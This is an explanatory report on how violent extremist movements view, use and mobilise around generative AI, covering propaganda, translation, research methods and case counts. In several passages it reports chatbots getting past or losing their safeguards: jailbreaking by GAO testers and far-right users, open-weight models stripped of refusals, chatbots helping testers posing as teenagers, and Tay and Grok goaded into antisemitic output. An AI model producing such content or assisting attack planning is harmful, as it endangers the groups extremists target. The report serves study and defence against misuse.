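# How extremist movements interpret, exploit and mobilise around advanced AI

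## Extremist movements, generative AI and the evidence about both

Violent extremism is the use or support of violence to advance an ideology that treats another group or the existing order as an enemy to destroy. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video on request. Extremists began using these systems in the early 2020s, mostly for propaganda. Since 2025, investigators in Europe and North America have described a series of plots and attacks in which a suspect had consulted a chatbot. Extremists also argue about AI, and in a few recent cases it has been an apparent motive for violence. Opposition to AI is in itself a lawful and widespread political position and is not a sign of extremism.

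### The milieus

Researchers often speak of milieus instead of organisations because much extremist activity takes place in loose online communities without membership lists. In *AI Extremism*, an early survey of the field, Baele and Brace (2024) use J. M. Berger's definition of extremism as a worldview that sets a fixed "us" against a fixed and hostile "them". They add that nobody can draw a precise line between extremist communities online and the mainstream around them.

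The far right ranges from parties that contest elections to neo-Nazi cells. Its adherents believe that outsiders threaten their nation or race, and they often hold a conspiracy theory about who directs the threat. Militant accelerationism is the far-right doctrine that waiting for society to collapse is not enough, and that violence should hasten the collapse so that a new racial order can follow. According to *Behind the Skull Mask* (Kriner, Barbarossa and colleagues, 2024), its followers think that the collapse has already begun and see their task as speeding it up. The name is confusing in discussions of AI because people who merely want faster technological progress also call themselves accelerationists. The Accelerationism Research Consortium's *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism* distinguishes the violent doctrine from Nick Land's technology-centred philosophy and from left-wing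 theories of the same name.

Salafi-jihadism, the ideology of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, holds that armed struggle is a religious duty. Unlike the other movements, it still has armed organisations with commanders and territory to fight over, including the factions of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria.

Violent misogyny centres on the online world of "incels", or involuntary celibates, men who blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships. Most never attack anyone, but some celebrate those who do, and the attackers are sometimes very young. In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three female classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. Baumgartner (2025), in *AI at the Centre*, considers his deliberate choice of girls clear evidence of a misogynist motive.

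Nihilistic violent extremism, the newest and most disputed label, refers to online communities that celebrate violence for its own sake, with little or no political programme. The usual example is 764, a network whose members coerce children into sexual exploitation and self-harm. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that such cases made up "a large chunk" of 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, PolitiFact reported. Bennett Clifford, a threat-intelligence analyst, traces the term to a 2025 US Justice Department court filing and wants it retired, arguing that it covers too wide a range of behaviour to be useful. A label this broad can also raise case counts without any change in the violence.

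Eco-extremists believe that violence against industrial civilisation is justified because it is destroying wild nature. Insurrectionary anarchists reject the state and capitalism, and want small autonomous groups to attack now instead of building a mass movement first. Mauro Lubrano's book *Stop the Machines* places both movements, together with eco-fascism, at the core of anti-technology extremism, the belief that people must use violence to stop modern technology, or one technology such as AI. The best-known precedent is Theodore Kaczynski, who spent 17 years posting bombs to computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives.

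Research on how extremists use AI tends to overlook these last two milieus. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), written by Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky for VOX-Pol, compares Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic networks. It finds that all four make AI images and videos, but for quite different purposes. Jihadist images mostly avoid gore, which can trigger moderation systems, and human faces, which Salafi doctrine forbids depicting. Far-right users put mass murderers into cute or comic scenes and add the number of their victims.

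### What the technology does

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele defines generative AI as models that learn patterns from existing text, images, sound or video and then create similar material. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots, is trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and further training teaches it to answer questions. The same model can translate, summarise, write computer code and explain technical subjects, so it can serve a student, a propagandist or a person planning an attack. AI also includes systems that recognise faces or choose moves in a conflict, but Baele expects generative systems to matter most for extremism in the near term. They require less skill and equipment, and they add directly to thirty years of growth in extremist material online.

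A developer's control over a model depends on where it runs. A hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on its company's computers, so the company can record requests, refuse to answer them, close accounts or replace the model. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, alter and run offline on their own computer. Its developer cannot see the requests or recall the files.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping people cause harm. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as would-be attackers to four leading chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they encountered denials, removed answers and suspended accounts, but got past the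 safeguards each time with common techniques. Getting past safeguards is usually called jailbreaking, which OpenAI, as quoted by DW, describes as "attempts by a malicious actor to prompt the model into providing disallowed content".

Users can go further with open-weight models and remove the safeguards. In *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that helps technology firms deal with terrorist material, reports testing 27 models, including two with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the models that still had their safeguards, whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was. Falcon3, an open model, ranked with Anthropic's Claude as the safest. The danger of open release therefore comes more from what users can do to a model afterwards than from how it behaves when released.

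Whether any of this changes what attackers can do depends on uplift, the extra capability a person gains from AI over what other available sources would give. GAO's staff found no new information in the answers they received from chatbots, but the chatbots assembled within hours material that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to pull together.

### AI as tool and AI as grievance

Most of the research is about what extremists do with AI. Some studies document actual use, while others start from what the tools make possible, which analysts call their affordances, and infer who might want them. The recurring uses are translation, propaganda, misinformation and attack planning. Neves (2026) puts these in proportion in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, noting that the most sophisticated harm done with AI still comes from cybercriminals, from whom extremists are learning.

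A smaller body of work covers how AI affects the conditions that produce extremism. A worker who loses a job to software may become angrier and easier to recruit. Residents may resent a data centre built in their town without their agreement. People who fear that AI will end humanity may conclude that lawful protest is too slow. All of this can happen to people who have never used a chatbot, so Veilleux-Lepage sorts such cases by the grievance behind them, whether over work, state power or personal life.

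The distinction matters because better safeguards can address the danger of AI as a tool but not anger at the industry. A company whose chatbot never helped an attacker could still have its offices targeted. The evidence also differs, because investigators can recover a suspect's chat logs but cannot determine from his phone how much of his anger came from automation.

### From forecast to casework

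Almost all early work on the subject was forecasting. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by twenty-six authors from fourteen institutions, argued that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to attribute. Twitter users had already set a small precedent in 2016, when they goaded Microsoft's experimental chatbot Tay into racist, antisemitic and misogynist rants soon after its launch. In 2020 Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, commissioned by OpenAI, showed how easily a language model could produce extremist text.

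ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made a capable model available to the public. Baele describes extremists' early experiments with generative AI, which included neo-Nazi images on Telegram, synthetic Islamic State chants, and an antisemitic chatbot that users of the message board 4chan built from Meta's Llama model. He still judged extremist use to be "sporadic and disjointed", with no strategy behind it.

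That judgement is now out of date. In January 2025 a man who had consulted ChatGPT while preparing set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* credits the case with bringing the subject to wide public attention. The Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing and the Pirkkala stabbings followed in May. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases and links them to over 70 deaths. The totals differ largely because Tech Against Terrorism also includes mass violence with no extremist motive and does not limit its count by region.

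Grievances about AI began to appear in the recorded cases in April 2026. Someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and four days later a 20-year-old allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

### How researchers know, and where each method misleads

The oldest research method is to collect what extremists post. Tech Against Terrorism had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated extremist material by 2023. Such archives are good evidence that a technique exists and of what it looks like. They are poor evidence of reach or persuasion, since a post may have ten viewers or ten million, and those viewers may not be persuaded. They can also mislead about how many people are posting. In 2022 the AI developer Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on 4chan's politics board and had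 a bot add tens of thousands of posts to it. According to Baele, human users took a long time to understand why the board had become so busy. An archivist counting posts at the time would have recorded a surge in racist activity that came mostly from one man's program.

Monitoring selected channels over time gives more context, but the findings depend on which channels are selected. *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech* follows 12 violent and non-violent far-right groups in Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, chosen to represent different ideological leanings. Twelve groups can show a range of attitudes to AI, but not how common each attitude is. Search terms also limit what researchers find. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) point out that moderation rules look for obvious names, slogans and incitement, while much AI-made extremist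 material is less explicit. Researchers who search for the same keywords will miss the same posts.

Public posts have a deeper bias towards propaganda, the one use of AI that its makers want strangers to see. Until 2026, outside experts inferred jihadists' use of AI mainly from forums and Telegram groups, and concluded that it was largely for propaganda and recruitment, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). The bias became clear only when Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They said both main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews after missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026).

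Interviews can reveal things that posts cannot, but former members may exaggerate, misremember, or tell the interviewer what seems to interest her. Those who agree to talk have left the group and may differ from those who stayed. The evidence also dates quickly. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) places the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, but ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that they mostly describe AI use from 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since then. Even so, the interviews are the strongest available evidence of AI use inside an armed group, though they cover only one group in one region.

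Court files and police statements provide the most reliable facts about individuals, sometimes including the questions a suspect typed. They cover only people whom the authorities identified, and the details often arrive late. Police in Montreal alleged in August 2026 that a teenager had used AI in planning a school attack, and two months later the details were still secret. These sources probably also over-represent hosted chatbots, since a company can hand over its records and a model running offline may leave none. Their main weakness is the lack of a comparison, because nobody knows how many people asked a chatbot for similar help, were refused and gave up, or how many attackers would have found the same facts with a search engine. As more people use chatbots, more suspects' phones will contain chatbot logs even if the chatbots contribute nothing.

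Researchers fill part of that gap by testing chatbots with dangerous questions. According to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, and CNN tested ten chatbots, with researchers posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. ASIS International reported that all but Claude and Snapchat's My AI helped in more than half of their responses. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts to its 27 models and received full refusals 57% of the time. The Christchurch Call Foundation, set up in response to the 2019 murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, instead tested how 11 chatbots respond when a user brings them a grievance, according to Jankowicz's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026).

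All these results measure what a model will produce for a tester, not how often real extremists ask or what they do with the answer. Tests can also underestimate or overestimate the help a real extremist would get. Tech Against Terrorism used single questions in English and considers its figures a floor, whereas GAO's staff were persistent professionals who may have got more than a frightened teenager would. Summaries can also distort the results. Tech Against Terrorism reported that around a third of *responses* gave usable help, but ICCT's summary changed this to a third of the *models*.

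Surveys are the main source of evidence on grievance because they can reach people who have never visited an extremist channel. They can show whether workers who fear automation are more likely to support radical parties. It is much harder to show that the fear caused the support, since both may result from a declining industry or a shrinking town. Support for violence is even harder to measure because so few people sincerely hold it that a handful of careless or joking answers can double the apparent figure. Almost nobody in any sample will go from approving of violence to committing it.

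## What extremist movements believe about AI and why they adopt or reject it

Far-right groups were posting about AI as early as 2017, five years before ChatGPT made the technology easy for them to use. Most of what they write about it is hostile, yet many of them use it. The same is broadly true of jihadists, though their reasons are partly different.

### The far right: a good machine in the wrong hands

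In *Navigating Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism in Israel, Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner (2023) examined far-right discussion of AI from April to July 2023 on Twitter, Gab, 4chan and the dark web, and in far-right publications. They identified four themes. Users complained that AI was biased against the right, claimed that Jews controlled it, shared ways around its restrictions, and discussed using it for attacks and disinformation. The researchers illustrate each theme with individual posts but give no totals, so it is unclear from the study how many people held these ideas.

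Complaints about AI bias often began with users asking ChatGPT political questions and posting its answers as proof that liberals controlled it. Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, wrote in early 2023 that every language model he had worked with had a "liberal/ globalist/ talmudic/ satanic worldview". The phrase combines an ordinary political grievance with an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

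Many conservatives with no extremist sympathies share the grievance about AI bias, and Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner accept that safeguards sometimes did produce bias. Academic tests have found bias in different directions. Sizoo, Che and colleagues note in *Why have far-right parties emerged as disproportionate adopters of generative AI?* that earlier tests generally found a lean to the left. They collected 39,780 answers from 17 models to yes-or-no policy questions. About 64% of the answers were economically right-wing and 60% were socially libertarian, but rewording the questions shifted the results. Extremists go further when they claim that a hidden group deliberately created the bias.

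Many far-right users also believe that AI would naturally share their views. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of its release in 2016, after it posted racist messages, and treated the episode as a lesson in design. Far-right users instead took it as evidence for what they called "Tay's Law", the claim that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist. Believers count a chatbot's racist output as confirmation and blame censorship when it refuses to produce any. They leave out the organised effort by 4chan users to make Tay post such messages.

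Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner found that many users blamed Jews for this supposed censorship. An author on one neo-Nazi website claimed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted licences for AI so that Jews and their allies could monopolise it. Readers who accepted the theory disagreed about how to respond. Some refused to use ChatGPT. Others urged people to use it heavily, hoping that their conversations would become training data and shift the model towards their views. Those with more technical skill wanted their own models. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto 4chan in early 2023, users quickly shared modified versions, and Torba announced plans for a model trained on 744 million Gab posts.

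In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, produced a stream of antisemitic posts and began calling itself "MechaHitler", which looked to believers in Tay's Law like confirmation. Torba declared that "incredible things are happening", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Combat Antisemitism Movement's *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism* reports that he later called the episode Grok's "brief liberation", as if the antisemitic Grok were the real one. As with Tay, users deliberately provoked some of the worst output. Neo-Nazis, for example, goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

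Two months earlier, British activists had made the opposite complaint about the same chatbot. Sibley and Bowes report in *Exploiting the Algorithm* that Paul Golding, who leads the anti-Muslim group Britain First, began posting in May 2025 that Grok leaned left. Later that month, after Grok refused to write an article supporting Tommy Robinson, a former leader of the English Defence League, his team asked Musk what had happened to it. Commenters called Grok anti-white, said that Jews owned it, or objected that it took its facts from Wikipedia. Some thought ChatGPT was less biased. They made these complaints even though Musk had warned in 2022 that training AI to be liberal was "deadly".

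Counts of posts give a better sense of which beliefs dominate. In *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech*, William Allchorn searched posts from October 2023 to February 2024 in 18 public Telegram channels for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". Posts about AI probably made up less than 2% of what the groups published, and he dropped Canada from the study because its far right had said so little on the subject. Only a handful of posts were positive. The hostile ones mostly attacked governments, police and international bodies, accusing them of using AI for "global control" or even "elimination of humanity". Few posts mentioned Jews or immigrants. One that did falsely claimed that European countries were spending pandemic recovery money on AI instead of on tackling illegal immigration.

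Dean (2025), in *AI or Aryan Ideals?*, gathered a larger sample of 850 posts about AI, posted up to April 2024 in 38 white supremacist Telegram channels. One post could contain several themes, so he counted 1,077 instances of themes. Of these, 375 expressed pessimism about AI and 91 expressed optimism. More than half of the pessimism concerned threats to humanity, especially surveillance and the loss of civil liberties. Another 114 instances presented AI as a threat to white people or to the movement, and 62 concerned the people who supposedly control it, whom posters more often called globalists than Jews. The far right often uses "globalist" as a code word for Jews, so the explicit references to Jews may understate the antisemitism.

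Dean chose channels that had already posted about AI, so his figures don't measure how much white supremacists in general care about it. His data also end eight months before X made Grok free to its British users, which gave everyone on the platform access to an image generator.

The largest category in Dean's sample was practical use, with 447 instances. Dean explains that posters who oppose AI still use it because they object to what governments and technology companies do with it, not to using it themselves. They therefore oppose whoever controls AI, whereas Theodore Kaczynski and his admirers oppose industrial technology as such. Some users also exploit the output of AI tools they consider hostile. One user asked an image generator for a traditional Viking family, got a black family, and posted the picture as support for the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately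 replacing white populations.

### What accelerationism means

There is much less evidence that the far right sees AI as a way to hasten the collapse of society. A 2024 study by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), an academic research network, links a 4chan user's call to massacre Jews to the accelerationist wish to destabilise society. It also describes a belief that Jews and a global elite created generative AI as a propaganda machine. Allchorn found that Rinaldo Nazzaro, who led the neo-Nazi accelerationist group The Base, was the most persistent person in his sample in asking chatbots about guerrilla warfare. These are examples of people who want AI to help with violence, and they do not amount to a theory in which AI itself brings the system down. Collapse is also not among the main themes Dean identified.

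Such a theory looks more common than it is because the word "accelerationism" covers several different ideas. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism and technology as a single, self-reinforcing process that escapes human control. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, took shape in Silicon Valley around 2022 among engineers and investors who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. They expect AI to bring abundance and reject most regulation. Militant accelerationists want society to collapse, and their doctrine does not depend on any particular technology.

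Land's influence on the Silicon Valley movement is easy to document. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named him among the "patron saints" in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Land's influence on the militants is disputed. Matthew Kriner, a specialist in the doctrine, regards militant accelerationism as an outgrowth of philosophical forms of accelerationism, including Land's and those of the anti-colonial left. A blog essay, CTWG's *Reflections on the Right and its Violence, Part II*, objects that fascists were promoting and practising these tactics decades before Land started blogging, and cites *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 American novel about race war.

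On tactics, the dates support the essay, though the militants may still have taken the name from philosophy. Their best-known text is *Siege*, a collection of newsletters by the American neo-Nazi James Mason from the 1980s. It calls for violence less plainly than its reputation suggests. According to *Think Global, Act Local*, from the British security research centre CREST, Mason's final issue offered readers a choice between total attack and total withdrawal from society, and called withdrawal "the only sane and realistic choice".

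### Jihadists: faces, voices and the fear of arrest

Jihadists argue about whether their religion allows them to use AI at all. The dispute centres on images, because a hadith (a report of what the Prophet said or did) forbids making images of living beings. Mainstream Muslim scholars disagree about how this applies to digital images. IslamWeb's *Electronic Photography Through Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a ruling on a widely used religious guidance site, acknowledges the disagreement and concludes that AI images of people are permissible.

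Many supporters of Islamic State take a stricter view. Criezis (2024), in *AI Caliphate*, collected 286 AI-made or AI-enhanced images from supporters' accounts on Instagram, Pinterest and other platforms. Some supporters complained that the style was un-Islamic, and the makers replied that only faces were forbidden. The most productive account, which supplied 215 of the images, later switched mostly to pictures of the group's flag. Criezis suggests that the criticism may have been the reason.

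The argument grew sharper after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, when a supporter posted a news bulletin with an AI presenter on a private Islamic State server. Supporters had made AI propaganda before, but *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts* (Borgonovo, 2024) records no earlier example inside the group's own communication network. Afghan Witness' *ISKP* describes two objections. Critics said that the presenter imitated a human being, and that developers had trained its synthetic voice on recordings of unbelievers, whose voices should not recite the Quran or read Islamic State news. The producer blurred the presenters' faces, but some critics still thought any human figure sinful. ICSVE, a research centre on violent extremism, reports that others wanted more bulletins, in English and other languages, to reach Muslims in the West.

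The producer continued despite the religious objections. In June 2024, Afghan Witness expected AI presenters to be a passing trend among younger supporters and thought established media groups might never adopt them. In July 2025, *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) described supporters as using AI to produce and spread propaganda despite "theological quibbles". The objections appear to have changed how some AI material looked more than they reduced the use of AI.

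Official Islamic State guidance shows more concern about surveillance than about images. According to Ingram (2026), counter-terrorism authorities consider the group's Afghan branch, Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the jihadist group most active in encouraging attacks in the West. ISKP's main English-language publication, the magazine *Voice of Khurasan*, introduced a technology supplement in July 2023. HSToday reported that the supplement's unnamed author linked the arrests of "countless" members to their use of technology but told readers not to fear it.

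*Light of Darkness* (Nunez-Guerra, 2025) analysed the seven issues of the supplement that ISKP published up to June 2025. The early issues covered passwords, tracking and online traces. The seventh presented the use of AI as *fard al-ayn*, a duty that binds each Muslim individually. Its suggested uses included translation, persuasive messages and the analysis of counter-terrorism narratives. These all involve text, so the dispute about faces does not apply to them. The seventh issue also warned against relying too much on automation, compared how four chatbots handle users' data, and advised against using two of them for anything sensitive.

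A group may declare a duty that its members do not carry out. Nunez-Guerra notes that ISKP still rarely discusses AI in its media, which she attributes to distrust of outside systems and a belief that the group's existing tools are good enough.

Far-right channels also fear surveillance, but in the posts that Allchorn and Dean collected, they mostly use that fear to accuse governments and elites. ISKP instead treats surveillance as an operational problem and gives its readers rules for avoiding arrest.

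### When a tool fits a movement

Baele and Brace argue that a technology makes certain actions possible but does not make anyone perform them. In their account, whether a group adopts a tool depends on whether it is compatible with the group's norms and values and makes strategic sense given the group's goals, resources and risks. A group may therefore reject a useful tool because its members find it shameful, or ignore an acceptable one because it brings no advantage.

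They expect AI to help propagandists in several ways. A few people can produce far more material, in more languages and with less skill, and the model may suggest ideas they would not have thought of. They also identify three drawbacks. The material may be of poorer quality, which they expect to stop being a problem as models improve, but better models do not remove the other two.

One risk of using AI has been called *legitimacy hazard*. A preacher or ideologue who passes off machine-made texts as his own may lose his authority when followers find out. The risk is greatest where authority rests on learning, as it does for clerics, and religious rulings that restrict the use of AI can increase it. A second risk, *authenticity depletion*, can affect even groups that care little about rank or learning. A movement that fills its channels with synthetic material may seem to have few real people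 behind it and lose ground to rivals that seem more genuine.

From this they predicted that Islamic State would keep human authors for religious edicts and for poetry, which brings prestige, but let AI help with magazines and with unofficial supporters' social media activity. They added that a group losing ground may take more risks and use AI closer to its core output. They based this on prospect theory, the psychological finding that people accept gambles more readily when they face a loss.

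Britain First and ISKP show how the same drawbacks of using AI affect very different groups. Former members of the British National Party founded Britain First in 2011. Its followers do not look to it for scholarship, and one of its AI videos shows the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, giving money to refugees on a boat and running away. The scene is so obviously invented that it cannot expose the group as a fraud, so the risk to its legitimacy is small. Its ideology also does not forbid images of people. However, Golding and his followers regard Grok, the AI tool they rely on, as politically hostile, and the company behind it can change or restrict it at any time.

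Britain First uses little AI, although on this reasoning it should use it freely. Sibley and Bowes found 27 AI-made posts among the 1,192 it published between 1 January and 9 May 2025, or about 2%. Across the seven British groups and activists in their study, they found 62 among 4,664. They may have missed some, since most of the AI images carried no label. The restraint may be partly due to a need for authenticity, because a group that claims to speak for angry local people needs to show real crowds at its rallies.

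The norms are a much bigger obstacle for ISKP. It claims religious authority, its supporters argue over whether human images are sinful, and a doctrinal mistake could damage its credibility with the people it most wants to impress. Its behaviour up to 2025 roughly matches the prediction. Supporters who made AI newscasts about its attacks in 2024 had not publicly worked with its official media foundation, while the official supplement encouraged members to use AI for translation and messaging.

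The idea of legitimacy hazard can hide the difference between objections to deception and objections to the content itself. In the supporters' quarrel over the Moscow bulletin, critics knew that the producer had used AI and objected to the human figure and the voice. Nobody accused him of deception. Openness about AI protects a propagandist from being caught out, but it does not help with an audience that considers the picture itself forbidden.

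### Why far-right parties use generative AI more

Far-right parties have been the most active users of generative AI among European political parties, according to earlier research cited by Sizoo and colleagues. That research describes how Alternative for Germany, France's National Rally and Italy's Lega systematically used AI images in the 2024 European Parliament elections. To explain this, Sizoo and colleagues tested language models and interviewed 11 experts in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands.

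One explanation is that cheap content helps new parties with little money, few members and limited access to established media more than it helps rivals with large press offices. This fits small newcomers better than it fits the National Rally, which won more votes than any other French party in that election.

The style of far-right campaigns is a more convincing reason for their use of AI. These campaigns rely on emotional stories, clear heroes and villains, and threatening outsiders, all of which image generators can produce on demand. Platforms then favour material that provokes a reaction, including angry replies from opponents.

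The researchers give most weight to how the parties treat the truth. Mainstream parties risk alienating their core voters if they spread invented scenes, but lose attention online if they don't. Far-right parties risk less by spreading them, or in Baele and Brace's terms, face less "legitimacy hazard". One interviewee, Sebastian Pieper, said these parties reduce the risk further by leaving more extreme material to friendly influencers while their official channels stay within the law. Baele and Brace expected a similar split between Islamic State and its unofficial supporters.

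Sizoo and colleagues also blame weak regulation, because European rules require platforms to remove illegal content but leave much harmful political material alone. The rules apply to every party, so weak regulation can explain why such campaigns are possible but not why one side runs more of them.

The weakest explanation is that the models themselves favour the far right. The researchers suggest that the right-libertarian lean in their results could make far-right text easier to generate. They also found that the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Grok models never refused a question, while one Claude model refused about 10%. But answers to a yes-or-no quiz are weak evidence of how a model writes campaign material, and social libertarianism conflicts with many of these parties' positions on abortion and gender. The researchers did not test image generators, which were used in the campaigns they set out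 to explain. They interviewed outside experts, not the campaign staff who chose to use AI.

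## How AI is used to make and spread propaganda

Propaganda usually starts from something that already exists, such as a leader's speech, an old execution video, a news photograph or a rumour about a crime. Someone then writes or translates the words, makes pictures or film, adds a voice or music, and posts the result. Tech Against Terrorism analysed its archive of more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces and concluded that extremists now use generative AI at all of these stages, mostly to do familiar work faster. The archive cannot show what share of propaganda involves AI, because it does not count the human-made material in the same spaces.

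### Drafting and translation

Text is the easiest thing to produce with AI and the hardest for researchers to recognise as AI-generated, because it has no visible flaws such as misshapen hands or garbled lettering. Most evidence about drafting therefore comes from cases in which someone announced that they had used a chatbot. *Weapons of Mass Hate Dissemination* (Borgonovo, 2024) describes a far-right Telegram user who posted a language model's review of an accelerationist manifesto. Few people will read a long manifesto, and a short review spreads more easily. The model saved the work of writing a summary, but a person chose which manifesto to promote.

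Translating propaganda takes far less labour with AI than it used to. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo (2026) calls translation a bottleneck for jihadist groups, which have to reach many supporters who don't read Arabic. In the early 2010s, the Indonesian ideologue Aman Abdurrahman translated works by al-Qaeda and Islamic State from his prison cell. His translations inspired many Indonesian radicals to pledge allegiance to Islamic State, and a Malaysian who later attacked a police station also drew on them. A chatbot can now produce a usable translation of such a text in minutes, but it can't supply the reputation Aman built through his translations or his judgement about which texts would matter to Indonesians.

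It is unclear when Islamic State's own media began translating with AI. Yeo, citing a Tech Against Terrorism briefing, writes that the al-Furqan Foundation, an official outlet, appeared to have used AI to transcribe and translate an August 2023 announcement that the group had a new leader. Criezis cites the same briefing but credits supporters with transcribing the leaders' messages, which would mean that the organisation itself had not yet adopted the technology.

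### Pictures, and what the counts measure

A conventional campaign picture needs a photographer, a designer, a location and time for editing. In *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, a study of German parties, Kruschinski and Votta (2026) point out that an image generator makes one in minutes or seconds. It can also depict events that never happened.

Criezis's February 2024 study, which categorised 286 pro-Islamic State images, gives the closest look at how jihadist supporters use that ability. Criezis searched Instagram for supporters' accounts, noticed the same style of cartoon on several of them, and found its maker by checking the lists of accounts they followed. Most of the images came from that person's account, so the study's percentages largely describe one prolific supporter. Some of the other accounts contributed images that were not explicitly pro-Islamic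 State.

The group's flag appeared in 45% of the images. Criezis also reports that executions made up 44% of the data set and terrorist attacks 33%, and adds the two to conclude that 77% of the content projected violence towards out-groups. That would be about 220 of the 286 images, yet only 121 showed a weapon. The percentages more likely refer to the images that Criezis had coded as violent. In that case, the finding is only that when these supporters depicted violence, they usually showed an execution or an attack on an enemy. Pictures of men riding into battle, by contrast, showed comrades together and left the enemy out.

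In about 22% of the images, the maker had blurred the flag or covered it with a sticker to get past moderation. This figure depends heavily on which sites Criezis searched, because the main account blurred its flags on Meta's platforms but posted clear versions on Pinterest and the art site Pixiv.

The supporters still did a good deal of the work by hand. Image generators did not reliably reproduce the flag, and Criezis found that people who combined AI with drawing and photo-editing software could make a much wider range of pictures than with AI alone. One maker polled followers about which styles they wanted next. Image generators have improved since then, so makers now have less to correct.

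The often-repeated figure of 8,000 far-right AI images comes from Borgonovo. It is the combined number of pictures on two Telegram channels that Borgonovo chose because they were devoted to AI imagery. The total shows how much a couple of dedicated channels can publish, but not how common such images are on Telegram as a whole. It may also include some pictures made without AI. Borgonovo sorted the material into three kinds without giving their proportions: pictures glorifying Nazi soldiers and other fighters, racist and antisemitic scenes, and memes. The most popular memes used Pepe the Frog and Moon Man, cartoon figures that the far right had taken over years before anyone could generate them with AI.

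A smaller but better-documented collection covers a legal party, Alternative for Germany (AfD), and the far-right accounts around it. For *Generative AI and the German Far Right*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, Hiller and Maristany de las Casas (2025) gathered 883 posts containing AI material from 92 accounts, dating from April 2023 to November 2024. They began with official AfD accounts and worked outwards to far-right magazines, music channels and individual supporters. They looked for signs such as deformed limbs, overly glossy skin and mismatched lip movements, and checked individual posts with detection software. They aimed for about 200 posts from each platform, so the sample cannot show which platform or account uses AI most. They also found AI material harder to identify as image quality improved, and believe they missed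 some.

### Voices, presenters and invented people

AI can translate a speech and voice the translation, so English speakers can now listen to Hitler without subtitles or an actor. One video posted on X in February 2024 combined real wartime footage with an AI-generated English version of a 1935 speech. GNET reports that it drew nearly eight million views and was still online in October 2025. Because the footage and the original speech are real, the video may look more like a historical document than propaganda.

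With a synthetic presenter, a propagandist needs no studio or camera and avoids the danger of showing his face. The newsreader that an Islamic State supporter introduced after the 2024 Moscow attack was useful for these reasons, despite the religious dispute over its human form. Supporters have since used AI to animate the dead. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026) reports that Moustafa Ayad, a researcher at ISD, described a video in which the late Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi appears to deliver speeches again. Other creations show him in a meadow surrounded by flowers. Supporters also share fakes made elsewhere. An AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and Bill Clinton in bed, supposedly from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, often appears on Islamic State accounts, presented as proof of Western decadence.

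Hiller and Maristany de las Casas identified three female influencers on the German far right who exist only as AI images. Their profiles comment on current affairs from a woman's point of view and share supposedly personal details, so that followers feel they know them. Using invented influencers avoids having to recruit real women, who may change their minds and risk losing their jobs over what they post. Somebody still has to decide what views the profiles express and keep their stories consistent.

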